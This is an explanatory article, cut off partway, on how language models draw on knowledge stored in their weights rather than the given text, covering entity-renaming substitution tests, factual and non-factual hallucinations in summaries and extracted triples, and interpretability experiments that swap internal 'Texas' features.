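# How language models use knowledge that is not in the text, and how substitution tests detect it

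## What it means to use knowledge that is not in the text

A language model retains much of what it learns from the very large collection of text it is trained on. When someone gives it a news report, a chapter of a novel or a patient's notes and asks a question, the answer can come from that document, from what the model learned earlier, or from both. The wording of the answer rarely shows which. Researchers try to separate the two sources by changing the names in the document, asking the same question again and comparing the answers.

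Consider an invented passage about a famous person:

> Marie Curie reached the hotel late on Tuesday. She had left two notebooks on the train, and she asked the porter to telephone the station.

And the same passage with an invented name:

> Mirel Tavosk reached the hotel late on Tuesday. She had left two notebooks on the train, and she asked the porter to telephone the station.

Suppose we ask a model what the notebooks contained. Given the first version, it could well answer that they held notes on radioactivity from Marie Curie's laboratory at the Sorbonne. Given the second, the only supported answer is that the passage gives no indication. The first version contains exactly the same information about the notebooks, so the model can only have got the radioactivity from what it had learned about her.

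### Terms

Stored knowledge is what a model learned in training and holds in its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Researchers call this "parametric knowledge", and Augenstein (2026) defines it the same way in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. The input text is the passage, document or headline that the model has to work from.

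An entity is a named person, place, organisation, work, product or similar item; some studies also count dates and numbers. An inferred entity is one that appears in the model's output or internal processing although its name is not in the input text. In the answer about the notebooks, the Sorbonne is an inferred entity.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or no information. Developers publish such dates, sometimes two for the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page for a model released in September 2026, lists a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most complete and dependable. Both are in June 2026.

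### Reading always needs some outside knowledge

Some passages can be understood only with stored knowledge, so using it is not always a fault. *The KITMUS Test* (Arodi, Pömsl and colleagues, 2022) contains short passages in which readers cannot tell from the text alone whom a pronoun refers to. In one, Servin is a judge and Kea is a baker. They meet at a park, and after a long day of deciding cases in a law court, "he" is happy to relax. The passage gives Servin's occupation, but the reader has to know that judges decide cases in law courts to work out that "he" is Servin. Similarly, in a passage about Mujica, a model, and Rosenow, an architect, the reader has to know what architects do to tell which of them is reminiscing about a career of designing buildings.

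Six people tried a sample of the passages. When they saw the sentences that introduce the characters, they agreed with the intended answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Without those sentences, they agreed less than 10 per cent of the time, mostly because they replied that nobody could tell.

Arodi and colleagues then put the second fact in the text as well. They made up occupations and explained them in the passage, so that a reader learns, for instance, that a popesmer's work is "chodoling larely". People can still solve these passages by matching the words. A pronoun-resolution system based on BERT, a language model from 2018, could not. After training on the task, it got 94 per cent right on four-person passages with real occupations, but 26 per cent when both the occupation and its duties were made-up words, about the same as the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Results from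 a system that old don't show what current models can do. The made-up words may also have hurt the system simply because they were strange, and tests that replace names could have the same problem.

The judge is a case of needed background, because the text makes no sense without it. A true but unstated addition is different, since the text makes sense without it. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o four sentences about the Boeing 717, such as that it is a jet airliner and has two engines, and asked it to describe the aircraft "with this information". The response added that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers. Across nine models of that period, about a third of the sentences in such responses had no support in the supplied text, even when that text ran to 30 sentences or more. An automatic check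 classified the sentences, so the figure is a rough measure of how often the models add information when the instruction doesn't forbid it. It does not measure how many of the additions were wrong.

Stored knowledge can also override the text. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that describes the earth as flat. A model that answers "spherical" is using stored knowledge instead of the text. This is an error if the user wants to know what the document claims, but not if they want to know the actual shape of the earth.

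In the same experiments, models also often failed in the opposite way, leaving needed background knowledge unused when given a text. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to 36 per cent of a set of biology questions when it had no text, and to 60 per cent when it had a relevant text that supplied only part of the answer. The researchers had first confirmed that the model could supply the missing part, and the instructions told it to use its own knowledge. Eliminating the use of stored knowledge is therefore not a sensible goal.

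### The substitution test, step by step

A substitution test runs the same task on the original text and on a copy with the identifying terms replaced. Researchers first decide which terms to replace. The hotel passage has only one. A longer text about Marie Curie might also mention polonium, Warsaw or a husband called Pierre, and any of these could allow the model to identify her even after her name is replaced. Researchers therefore sometimes add a recognition check, in which they ask the model to identify the source or subject of the renamed text.

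The next step is to make the replacements, which must be consistent. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) describes a find-and-replace procedure for questions about Harry Potter. Its 83 rules run from the longest string to the shortest, so that a rule for a short name cannot damage a longer name that contains it. Related names must also change together. *Privacy-Preserving RAG by Concealing Sensitive Information from External LLMs* (2026) gives the example that if Saudi Arabia becomes Qatar, Riyadh must become Doha. If "John" becomes "Mike", "John Jordan" must become "Mike Cruz" throughout. Documents with many dates and totals need further rules to stay coherent.

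Next the researcher updates the expected answer. If the question asks who reached the hotel, the right answer to the renamed version is Mirel Tavosk, and a grader still using Marie Curie as the answer would mark a correct reply as wrong. Other answers, such as the number of notebooks, stay the same. The procedure in *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) replaces the entity that answers the question with another of the same type, drawn from a large list, everywhere in the passage and records the replacement as the new correct answer.

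Some questions cannot be used after renaming. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a benchmark on hidden hostility in polite dialogue, dropped 17 of 525 questions because the answer depended on the name or because reviewers could not settle a doubt about the replacement. Even when a question can still be used, removing a name can take away context that a careful reader would legitimately use.

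The researcher then runs the task again with the same model, instructions and settings. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so it helps to collect several answers to each version. Otherwise, the researcher can mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the name.

The comparison should go item by item, because two averages can be close even when many individual answers have changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Only the pairs of answers show which ones depended on the name, and a person or program has to read them to tell whether the stored knowledge was needed background, a harmless addition or an override.

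### What to put in place of a name

The choice of replacement decides what the test measures.

| Replacement | In the hotel passage | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | PERSON_1 | Removes the person and every hint of language or origin in the name; the text no longer reads naturally |
| Invented name | Mirel Tavosk | Removes the person and keeps a natural sentence; the name itself may be hard to process |
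| Ordinary name | Helen Marsh | Removes the person and keeps a familiar kind of name; other people with that name may come along with it |
| Another famous name | Agatha Christie | Exchanges one body of stored knowledge for another; the notebooks may now contain a detective plot |
| Partial replacement | Mirel Tavosk, wife of Pierre Curie | Leaves clues to the original and can create statements that contradict stored knowledge |

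Placeholders are the oldest method here. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) traces them to work on reading comprehension by Hermann and colleagues in 2015. It extends the method by replacing names throughout the training data, so that the model has no names to attach facts to.

An ordinary name is less neutral than it seems. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) predicts a person's nationality by prompting a model to recall famous people with "this exact name or a very similar name". Helen Marsh may not be famous, but her name may still lead a model to recall other Helens and other Marshes.

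Results are hardest to interpret when only some of the entities are replaced. In a translation test, *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) reports that the score of the model Bloomz fell by 5 to 10 points when one entity in a sentence changed and by 10 to 20 when all of them did, which suggests that replacing more entities has a larger effect. But in tests on encyclopedia articles, *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell until about half the entities were new and then partly recovered. A half-renamed article contains false claims about people and places that are still recognisable, so the model has to handle contradictions as well as unfamiliar names.

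### Why one set of names is not enough

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) did the most careful early work on these choices in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*. They studied models that answer a question by marking a stretch of the passage. Where the answer was a person, an organisation or a place, they changed its name throughout the passage, the question and the expected answer. The new names were other answers from the same test, names from public databases such as the official United States name statistics, or random strings of letters. For each kind of name, they drew five random sets and averaged the results, since any one set may happen to be easy or hard.

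Changing the national origin of the replacement names changed the model's accuracy, even when the rest of the passage stayed the same. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, BERT found the right answer 54.6 per cent of the time with names from the United States and 44.8 per cent with names from China. Averaging over five sets of names reduces the effect of chance, but it cannot correct for a pool of names that is unusual as a whole, which is a reason to vary the pool too.

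| BERT, per cent correct | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 81.2 | 73.4 |
| Names from the same test | 78.7 | 59.0 |
| Names from databases | 78.8 | 50.4 |
| Random strings | 76.9 | 25.4 |

The two columns differ because the datasets were built differently. Annotators marked the answers in SQuAD, and the passages usually contain enough evidence to derive them. In TriviaQA, answers were matched to web pages automatically, and a page may contain the right name without any evidence that it is the answer. Yan and colleagues suspect that a model trained on such pairs learns to rely on the name.

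The rows separate the effect of losing stored knowledge from the effect of unfamiliar names. Replacement names from the same test take away what the model knows about the original person but still look like the names it saw in training. Names from databases and random strings are also less familiar. On SearchQA, another collection of web questions, two later models called RoBERTa and SpanBERT both lost about 13 points when names were swapped for others from the same test. With random strings, RoBERTa ended at 21.0 per cent and SpanBERT at 41.5. Testing only with random strings might have suggested that RoBERTa relied far more on stored facts, but most of the gap came from its trouble with odd-looking names. All of these models are old, so the sizes of the drops should not be applied to current ones.

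### Comparing familiar with unfamiliar texts

Renaming can lower accuracy by itself, so a drop in accuracy needs a baseline for comparison. The usual method is to apply the renaming to a second group of texts, which the model cannot have learned about, and measure how much accuracy falls there. The figures below are invented.

| Texts | Original names | New names | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the model | 90 | 82 | 8 |
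| Unknown to the model | 85 | 82 | 3 |

The model had no stored knowledge about the original names in the unknown texts, so the 3-point drop there comes from the renaming itself. If renaming alone also lowered the score on the familiar texts by 3 points, the remaining (90 − 82) − (85 − 82) = 5 points may be due to familiarity. But renaming alone could lower the score more on the familiar texts if articles about famous subjects are longer and contain more names.

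It is also hard to find texts that a model cannot have any knowledge of. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the dates at which the answers got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had a declared cutoff of January 2025, but its answers got worse at two points, February 2023 and December 2024. For GPT-OSS-120B, the paper lists a declared cutoff of July 2024, but the measured break came in September 2023, and the model's own answer when asked was September 2021. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that knowledge can also extend past the stated date. The release date is a safer limit, provided the developer does not later add newer facts to the model's standing instructions. A text written specially for the test avoids the problem.

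*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) gets around this problem in another way, by controlling what the model had seen. It uses TLA+, a language in which engineers describe how a computer system may behave so that a program can check the description for errors. The model reads an account in English and writes the TLA+ specification. TLA+ suits a substitution test because the checking program can confirm that a renamed task still describes the same behaviour.

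Renaming cut the share of correct answers from Claude Opus 4.8 from 28.3 to 18.2 per cent over 111 tasks. Most of this drop, which at first looked like memorisation, came from the grading. The benchmark accepts an answer only if it uses certain exact names, and in 78 of the tasks the English description omits at least one of them. A model can guess a conventional name like TypeOK, but not a random string like Octvcq, which the renamed version required instead. When Bisharat and colleagues regraded the answers by what the specifications do, on the 90 tasks where this was possible, the drop shrank to 3.1 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

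The controlled comparison used two copies of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, each trained on a different half of the tasks. Every task was therefore familiar to one copy and new to the other, so the familiar tasks did not differ in kind from the new ones. Renaming lowered scores by 4.9 points on the new tasks, where memory of the task could play no part, and by a further 3.3 points on the familiar ones. The interval for the further 3.3 points runs from −0.2 to 7.3, so there may be no extra drop. For a second model, Gemma 4 31B, the corresponding figures were 1.3 and 3.6 points, again too uncertain to show whether familiarity makes the drop larger.

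The probability that the Qwen model assigned to the reference solution was a more sensitive measure and gave a clearer result. Training on a task raised this probability, and renaming removed about half of the gain. Part of this drop was on keywords and other words that the renaming had not changed, so the original names had also been helping the model recall the rest of the solution.

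## Summaries and extracted data that contain unstated names and facts

A BBC article about asylum seekers quotes a "Mr Juncker" speaking to the European Parliament. A summary of the article by the language model BART called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct, but neither is in the article.

A model writes a summary one word or part of a word at a time, each time choosing one that is probable given the article and the summary so far. In its training text, "Juncker" often appeared next to "Jean-Claude" and his title, so those words are probable in the summary whether or not the article includes them. The same process can lead a model to add a surname when it continues a novel, or to expand an abbreviation incorrectly.

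Asking for a table of extracted facts encourages such additions even more. If the table has a column for nationality and the document doesn't state one, the model must either leave the cell empty or fill it with something it learned elsewhere.

### Factual and non-factual hallucinations

*FaithBench* (2024) distinguishes two senses of "hallucination". In the first, the model's statement is false. In the second, the source does not support the statement, which may still be true. For example, if a text describes the earth as flat, a model that answers "spherical" hallucinates in the second sense.

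Cao, Dong and Cheung combined the two senses in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021). They call an entity in a summary a hallucination if a reader could not infer it from the source. The hallucination is factual if it is true of the world, as "Jean-Claude" is, and non-factual if it is not.

Five people labelled the 2,838 entities in 800 one-sentence summaries that BART had written of BBC articles. They checked doubtful entities on Wikipedia and Google.

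| Label | Example | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Edinburgh Zoo, which the article names | 1,921 (67.7%) |
| Factual hallucination | Cardiff, for a chameleon found in "Marl Park" | 441 (15.5%) |
| Non-factual hallucination | "Waverley", as the name of a café in Sydney | 421 (14.8%) |
| Misused detail from the source | Swansea, a dead man's home town, as the site of a power station | 55 (1.9%) |

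About half of the unsupported entities were therefore true. The real share may be slightly higher, because the annotators also labeled an entity "non-factual" when they found nothing about it online.

### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

Cao and colleagues wanted a program that could tell the true additions from the false ones. Their method blanks out an entity in the summary, such as the city in "a chameleon that was found in a … park", and measures how probable the missing name is in two conditions. One model sees only the rest of the summary. Another also sees the article. With *e* for the entity, *c* for the rest of the summary and *S* for the source:

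> prior probability = P(*e* | *c*)
>
> posterior probability = P(*e* | *c*, *S*)

The article usually contains clues to a correct name. The one about the chameleon mentions RSPCA Cymru, the Welsh branch of an animal charity, which fits Cardiff better than Leeds. An article should contain no further evidence for a mistaken name, so adding it to the model's input should hardly raise that name's probability. With the article present, the average probability was 0.76 for supported entities, 0.60 for factual hallucinations and 0.13 for non-factual ones.

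The program classified each new entity using the labels of the 20 labelled entities with the most similar values, and whether the name appeared in the article. It separated true entities from false ones with 91.0 per cent accuracy, against 81.3 per cent for a program that treated every name missing from the article as false. A program that always answered "true" would have scored about 85 per cent, because about that share of the entities were true. Sorting entities into supported entities, factual hallucinations and non-factual hallucinations was harder, and only 61 per cent of those that the program labelled factual hallucinations were correctly labelled.

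The method also cannot show where a correct name came from. The article may make "Cardiff" more probable because it contains evidence for that name, or because it triggers recall of a story from the model's training data.

BART learned to add names partly from its training examples. BBC journalists had written the reference summaries, and in about 150,000 of some 200,000 training pairs the summary contained an entity that the article did not. When Cao and colleagues trained a model on CNN and Daily Mail articles instead, it gave low probabilities to many of the true additions to which the BBC-trained model gave high ones. This suggests that the added facts themselves often came from the BBC examples too.

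These rates come from a 2019 system and are weak evidence about current models. Later work has kept the distinction. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a 2025 survey, notes that additions the source doesn't support can still be accurate. *HALoGEN* (2025) counts such additions in summaries as hallucinations even when they are accurate. In its sample from the more capable summarisers of the time, 17 errors brought in outside information. One small model, OLMo 7B, made 11 of them, and the remaining six are too few to estimate a rate for any other model.

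### True facts that the document does not contain

Extraction turns a document into a list of facts that a program can search. Each fact is usually a triple of a subject, a relation and an object. Triples from many documents form a knowledge graph.

Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text*, illustrate the problem with a sentence stating that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, Germany, in 1879, was a theoretical physicist and developed the theory of relativity. The sentence supports the triple "Albert Einstein, profession, theoretical physicist" but not "Albert Einstein, nationality, Swiss". Einstein did become a Swiss citizen, but nothing in the sentence indicates this.

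Their own system prompts a model in three ways and pools the triples. It accepts a triple at once if at least two prompts produced it and both its subject and its object match words in the source. Other triples need either a supporting quotation or a looser word match. "Swiss" would fail the first test even if all three prompts produced it. But "Albert Einstein, nationality, German" might pass because "Germany" is in the sentence, although a birthplace does not establish a nationality.

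Scidonia's *Ghost Entities* measured how often unsupported triples occur. Scidonia, a vendor, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which have since had successors. The eight documents ranged from eighteenth-century prose to biomedical articles and Wikipedia. A program put a numbered marker before every phrase, and the models had to cite the phrases that supported each entity, event or relationship they extracted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then saw only the cited phrases and rated the support for each item from 1 (none) to 5.

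For every model, fewer than 2 per cent of the extracted entities were unsupported. The rate for relationships was 11.5 per cent for GPT-5.4, 1.0 per cent for Claude and 0.5 per cent for Gemini. GPT-5.4 did worst on the Wikipedia article about large language models, where 169 of its 231 relationships had no support in the phrases it cited. Many of these were authorship triples. For example, GPT-5.4 correctly listed Tom B. Brown as an author of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* but cited a phrase that contained only the title.

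Scidonia may be right to conclude that GPT-5.4 knew the authors from training, but an unsupported citation alone doesn't prove recall, because the judge never saw the rest of the article. In Scidonia's *Which LLM Finds People Best?*, a companion post about the same benchmark, the most common wrongly extracted person is a researcher mentioned in a citation in the document. GPT-5.4 could have read Brown's name elsewhere in the article and cited the wrong phrase. Claude did make this kind of mistake. One of its unsupported entities was *South Park*, which the article discusses, but not in the phrase Claude cited.

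Models may still use stored knowledge to find names, despite the lower rate for entities. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) replaced the category labels in a name-finding task, such as LOC for a location, with arbitrary letters. It concluded that the eight models it tested had not simply memorised which label goes with which entity. But the test left the names unchanged, so the models could still use whatever they knew about them.

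### Checking each item a second time

To remove unsupported items, Scidonia gives the model each extracted item a second time, with the phrases the model cited for it, and asks whether those phrases support the item. A program then deletes the items that fail. The share of GPT-5.4's extracted relationships that were unsupported fell from 11.5 to 0.2 per cent.

Much of that fall follows from the design, because the second pass and the scoring apply almost the same test to the same phrases. An item that survives the pass will therefore usually score well. The pass can also delete good items, such as *South Park*, which it would remove for its wrong citation. Among the people that Gemini extracted, the share of exact matches fell from 91.4 to 88.7 per cent after the pass. The second pass is still a useful filter for anyone who needs to trace every fact in a database to a passage.

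Checking an answer against the whole source avoids the problem of wrong citations. *ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) breaks a model's answer into small triples and uses another model to test each one against every part of the source, keeping the best match. Suppose the source describes enoki as a mushroom cultivated in China, but the answer has "northern China". The "China" triple passes and the "northern China" triple fails, so the program can mark the unsupported detail instead of rejecting the whole sentence.

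People do not fully agree on what counts as unsupported either. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported stretches in 100 of the answers. They agreed on roughly 80 per cent of the characters, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.58). A support check therefore has no exact standard to meet, and it does not show whether an unsupported detail came from the model's memory or from a loose reading of the text.

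### Renaming Einstein

A substitution test can help show whether an extracted fact came from the text or from the model's own knowledge. Suppose a model extracts "nationality, Swiss" from a sentence about Einstein. A researcher replaces Einstein's name with "Jonas Reuter" and runs the extraction again. If the model no longer extracts "Swiss", the original answer depended on Einstein's name.

If "Swiss" remains, the model may still have recognized Einstein from Ulm, 1879 and the theory of relativity, rather than inferred "Swiss" from the text. The researcher therefore has to replace those details too, but keep the birth in Germany, because a model might reason from it.

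| Sentence about | A model that recalls Einstein | A model that reasons from the birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein, born in Ulm, Germany; relativity | Swiss or German | German |
| Jonas Reuter, born in Ulm, Germany; relativity | Swiss or German, if it still recognises him | German |
| Jonas Reuter, born in Kassel, Germany; a theory of dyes | No nationality | German |
| Jonas Reuter, born in Porto, Portugal; a theory of dyes | No nationality | Portuguese |

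The table is most useful for the answer "German", because the original sentence alone doesn't show where that answer came from. The model may have remembered that Einstein was a German citizen for part of his life, or it may have guessed from Ulm. If changing the birthplace to Porto changes the answer to "Portuguese", the model is reasoning from the birthplace. The triple is still unsupported, but hiding the name would not fix it, because the error comes from a hasty inference.

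### Famous names in texts that give no answer

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) ran a similar test in October 2026, using the names of 995 of the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia pages. They put each name into short texts about an ordinary person. Some texts, such as "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden", contained no information about occupation, age or country. The models had to fill in these fields using only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise answer "cannot determine".

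The same texts also appeared with control names. One shared the famous person's first name, another shared the surname, a third differed from the full name by one edit, and a fourth was an unrelated invented name. Since the texts were otherwise identical, any difference between the answers must come from the name.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered "cannot determine" for occupation, age group and country. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the famous person's occupation in 17.0 per cent of cases, the age group in 14.9 per cent and the country in 6.8 per cent. It never did so with the invented names, and sharing only a first name or a surname with the famous person had no effect either. It classified Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment and described her as an entertainer in its written reasoning, although the text did not describe her that way.

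Of the 359 answers that GPT-5.6 Luna gave in these fields for famous names, 354 were true of the famous person. Checking them against an encyclopedia would give an accuracy of 98.6 per cent, although the text supported none of them. Wang and Song's results are the clearest evidence that a current model can add true but unstated facts from stored knowledge, and that not every current model does. But the texts were only a sentence or two long, and they collected one answer per prompt, so the percentages may not carry over to long documents.

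The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When Wang and Song added a warning that answers would be judged against expert labels and inaccurate annotators would be removed, the rate for occupation rose from 17.0 to 25.7 per cent. When they promised a bonus for every specific answer, it rose to 29.3 per cent. The warning was presumably meant to encourage care, but it could lead a model to add facts from its training data if the model interprets accuracy as truth about the world.

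Two changes brought the rate down to zero: reminding the model that the person in the text might merely share a name with someone famous, and replacing the name with a placeholder. The reminder also lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9 to 77.7 per cent, even where the text stated it. The placeholder raised that accuracy to 100 per cent, because the pronouns were enough to determine gender and the model no longer had a misleading name to go on. A placeholder doesn't work when the task is to identify the person.

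A general instruction to stay with the text may be weaker. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted wrong names in Wikipedia passages and asked older models for summaries. When GPT-4.1's summary mentioned the planted name or the original, it gave only the original about 12 per cent of the time. Telling models to use only the given text roughly halved such corrections.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* hides names during training as well. In one test, a small model trained this way and an otherwise identical model trained with names answered questions using Wikipedia passages found by a search. The model trained without names declined to answer 19 per cent of the questions, compared with 11 per cent for the other model, but still scored higher, at 44.9 against 35.7.

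### Whether a true addition is a fault

Cao and colleagues argue that adding true facts that are not in the source text can improve a summary. A reader who does not follow European politics learns more from "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" than from "Mr Juncker". Human writers also add background on purpose.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of texts. When they checked claims only against the source, the human summaries scored below the models' average on one collection, of science news. The human scores recovered when the check also allowed outside knowledge, which suggests that they had been low because the writers added true background.

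Additions are hardest to justify in extracted data. Someone who searches a knowledge graph built from contracts or medical records needs to be able to trace each fact to a document. If a document is wrong about who wrote a paper, the user may be looking for that error, and a correct name from the model's memory would hide it. The addition may also describe the wrong person, since a Sheryl Crow in a list of choir members may not be the famous singer. Fact-checking may catch a false addition, but it won't catch a true one because it doesn't test whether the fact came from the document.

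I think the purpose of the output should determine whether it includes facts that are not in the text. A summary for general readers can include background if the writer or the program verifies it and, ideally, marks it as an addition. A table meant to record what a document contains should leave a cell empty if the document doesn't give the information. Even in a summary, the model's facts may be out of date. Jean-Claude Juncker's term as president of the European Commission ended in 2019, so a model that added that title when summarizing a 2021 article about him would have been wrong.

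## Unstated entities inside the model: the Dallas and Texas experiment

When a model adds information to a summary or to extracted data, readers can find the addition in the output. But a model can also use an entity that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, a person asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas would think of Texas, then answer Austin. A model might do the same, or it might have learned in training that "Austin" tends to follow sentences about Dallas and capitals. The answer is the same either way, so researchers can't tell from the output alone how the model reached it. They have to examine the calculations inside the model and, ideally, change them.

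In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin", to which it assigned a probability of 98 per cent.

### Features and attribution graphs

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each word or part of a word, every layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and the model turns the final list into probabilities for the next word. No single number in the list stands for Texas, and most of the model's units, called neurons, each respond to several unrelated things.

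Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, with 30 million units called features, to imitate part of the model's calculations. Only a few features are active on any given text, which makes it easier to work out what each one responds to. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Several features responded to topics related to Texas, such as its law and government, and the team grouped them by hand under the label "Texas". They labelled other features by the words those features make more probable, such as "Austin".

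An attribution graph is a diagram of how the active features affected one another on a single prompt. Each arrow shows how strongly one feature raised or lowered the activity of another, or the probability of an output word. After the researchers removed the weak connections, the Dallas graph contained these paths:

- The Dallas features, with some help from features for "state", activate the Texas features.
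- The features for "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city.
- The Texas features and the capital-naming features together raise the probability of "Austin".
- The Dallas features also raise it directly, without passing through Texas.

According to the graph, Claude used a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin at the same time. But the graph describes the imitation network, which reproduces the real model imperfectly. It also takes the model's attention as given. Attention is the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, so the graph can't explain why the model drew on some words and not others. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, includes tools for validating such graphs. The most direct check is to change the features in the real model and see what it outputs.

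### Replacing Texas inside the model

Lindsey and colleagues ran the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, while the model processed the original Dallas sentence, they set the Texas features to minus two times their normal activity and added the California features at double strength. The sentence still contained "Dallas", but the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. They repeated the swap with four other places.

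| City in the other prompt | Features that replaced Texas | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is a substitution test in which the replacement happens inside the model. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt would also produce "Sacramento", but it would change both the city and the state, while the internal replacement leaves the city unchanged. If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, replacing the Texas features should have made little difference.

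The experiment is weaker evidence of how much of the ordinary answer comes through Texas, because the direct path from Dallas also contributes and the researchers pushed the features well outside their normal range. The three places outside the United States needed four times the strength of the two states, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a calculation about a state. Lindsey and colleagues also ran a gentler test, in which they suppressed features without adding any. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features also dropped, and the model favoured other state capitals, with Albany at 34 per cent and Sacramento at 33.

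### How far the result extends

These results come from one sentence and one model. Lindsey and colleagues present this example as a success, and they estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. So if a graph shows no inferred entity, that is weak evidence that the model isn't using one.

The paper contains a second example of an inferred entity, in which the prompt has no name to replace. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked which other symptom to check for, Claude suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentions the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested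 asking about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. A test that substitutes names would miss this inference, because the model reached the diagnosis from a description.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, repeated the exchange of states on a larger scale with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They tried all 2,450 ordered pairs of American states, and the model gave the intended capital in 72.8 per cent of them. Random sets of the same number of features worked in 0.7 per cent. For other kinds of question, the exchange worked for 77.8 per cent of pairs when the question asked for the author of the book in which a character appears, 41.7 per cent for the founder of the company that makes a product, and 18.9 per cent for the first name of a painting's artist.

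These rates may overstate the role of the unstated middle entity. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo could change the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of the three, and they searched for a strength that worked. They counted the pair as a success if any version produced the right capital, so some successes may have come from changing the features for the answer itself, which requires no middle step. But they also took the best of three random sets for each pair and searched for a strength that worked, so a gap this large suggests that the labelled features matter. Earlier analyses by hand also found very similar two-step circuitry in a third model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as Arora, Wu and colleagues note in *ADAG* (2026), their paper on a tool that automates the labelling of such graphs.

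A changed answer still doesn't prove that the internal exchange had the same effect as changing the words. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, measured how closely the two effects match. In one example, they replaced the software product "SLIB" with another, "JDeveloper", in questions about who developed it, and recorded how the hidden states changed. They then added that change halfway through the layers as the model processed a question about SLIB's programming language, without altering the question's wording. Finally, they replaced the name in that question too, which showed the change they were trying to reproduce.

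Each transplant's score was the share of error it removed, compared with assuming that nothing changes. Transplants removed 45 per cent of that error in a small Qwen model and 49 per cent in a small Llama model. In Gemma-2-2B they removed 22 per cent, but between 58 and 68 per cent in later runs that restored the usual marker at the start of the text, so a small formatting detail can greatly affect the result.

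The transplant was much worse at reproducing what was specific to each question. JDeveloper's developer is Oracle Corporation and its language is Java, so the right answer depends on which one the question asks for. In the small models, the transplant mainly reproduced the shift common to both questions. In the Llama model, the transplant predicted the question-specific part about 11 per cent worse than assuming no change. An internal replacement can therefore carry over much of a new entity's general effect and still get the particular fact wrong.

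### Measuring recall in two-step questions

A year before the Dallas experiment, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) looked for unstated entities across 45,595 two-step questions of 52 types. A typical prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The prompt doesn't name the singer, Stevie Wonder, whose mother is Lula. The study examined the two steps separately in three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model from 2023.

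For the first step, Yang and colleagues measured whether the description makes the model recall Stevie Wonder. They took the hidden state just after "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into word probabilities, as the model normally does only after its last layer:

> recall at a layer = log P(first part of "Stevie Wonder" | hidden state at that layer)

They then changed the description so that it no longer referred to Stevie Wonder and measured the model's recall of him again. In one version they changed the song, giving "the singer of 'Thriller'". In another they kept the song and changed the relation, giving "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". They counted how often recall was higher with the original description. If the description had no effect, this would happen half the time.

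Changing the relation is a stricter test than removing the title, because the title stays in both versions. The title "Superstition" could make the model recall Stevie Wonder merely because the two often occur together in training text. Removing the title would then lower the model's recall of him even if it had never worked out who the singer was.

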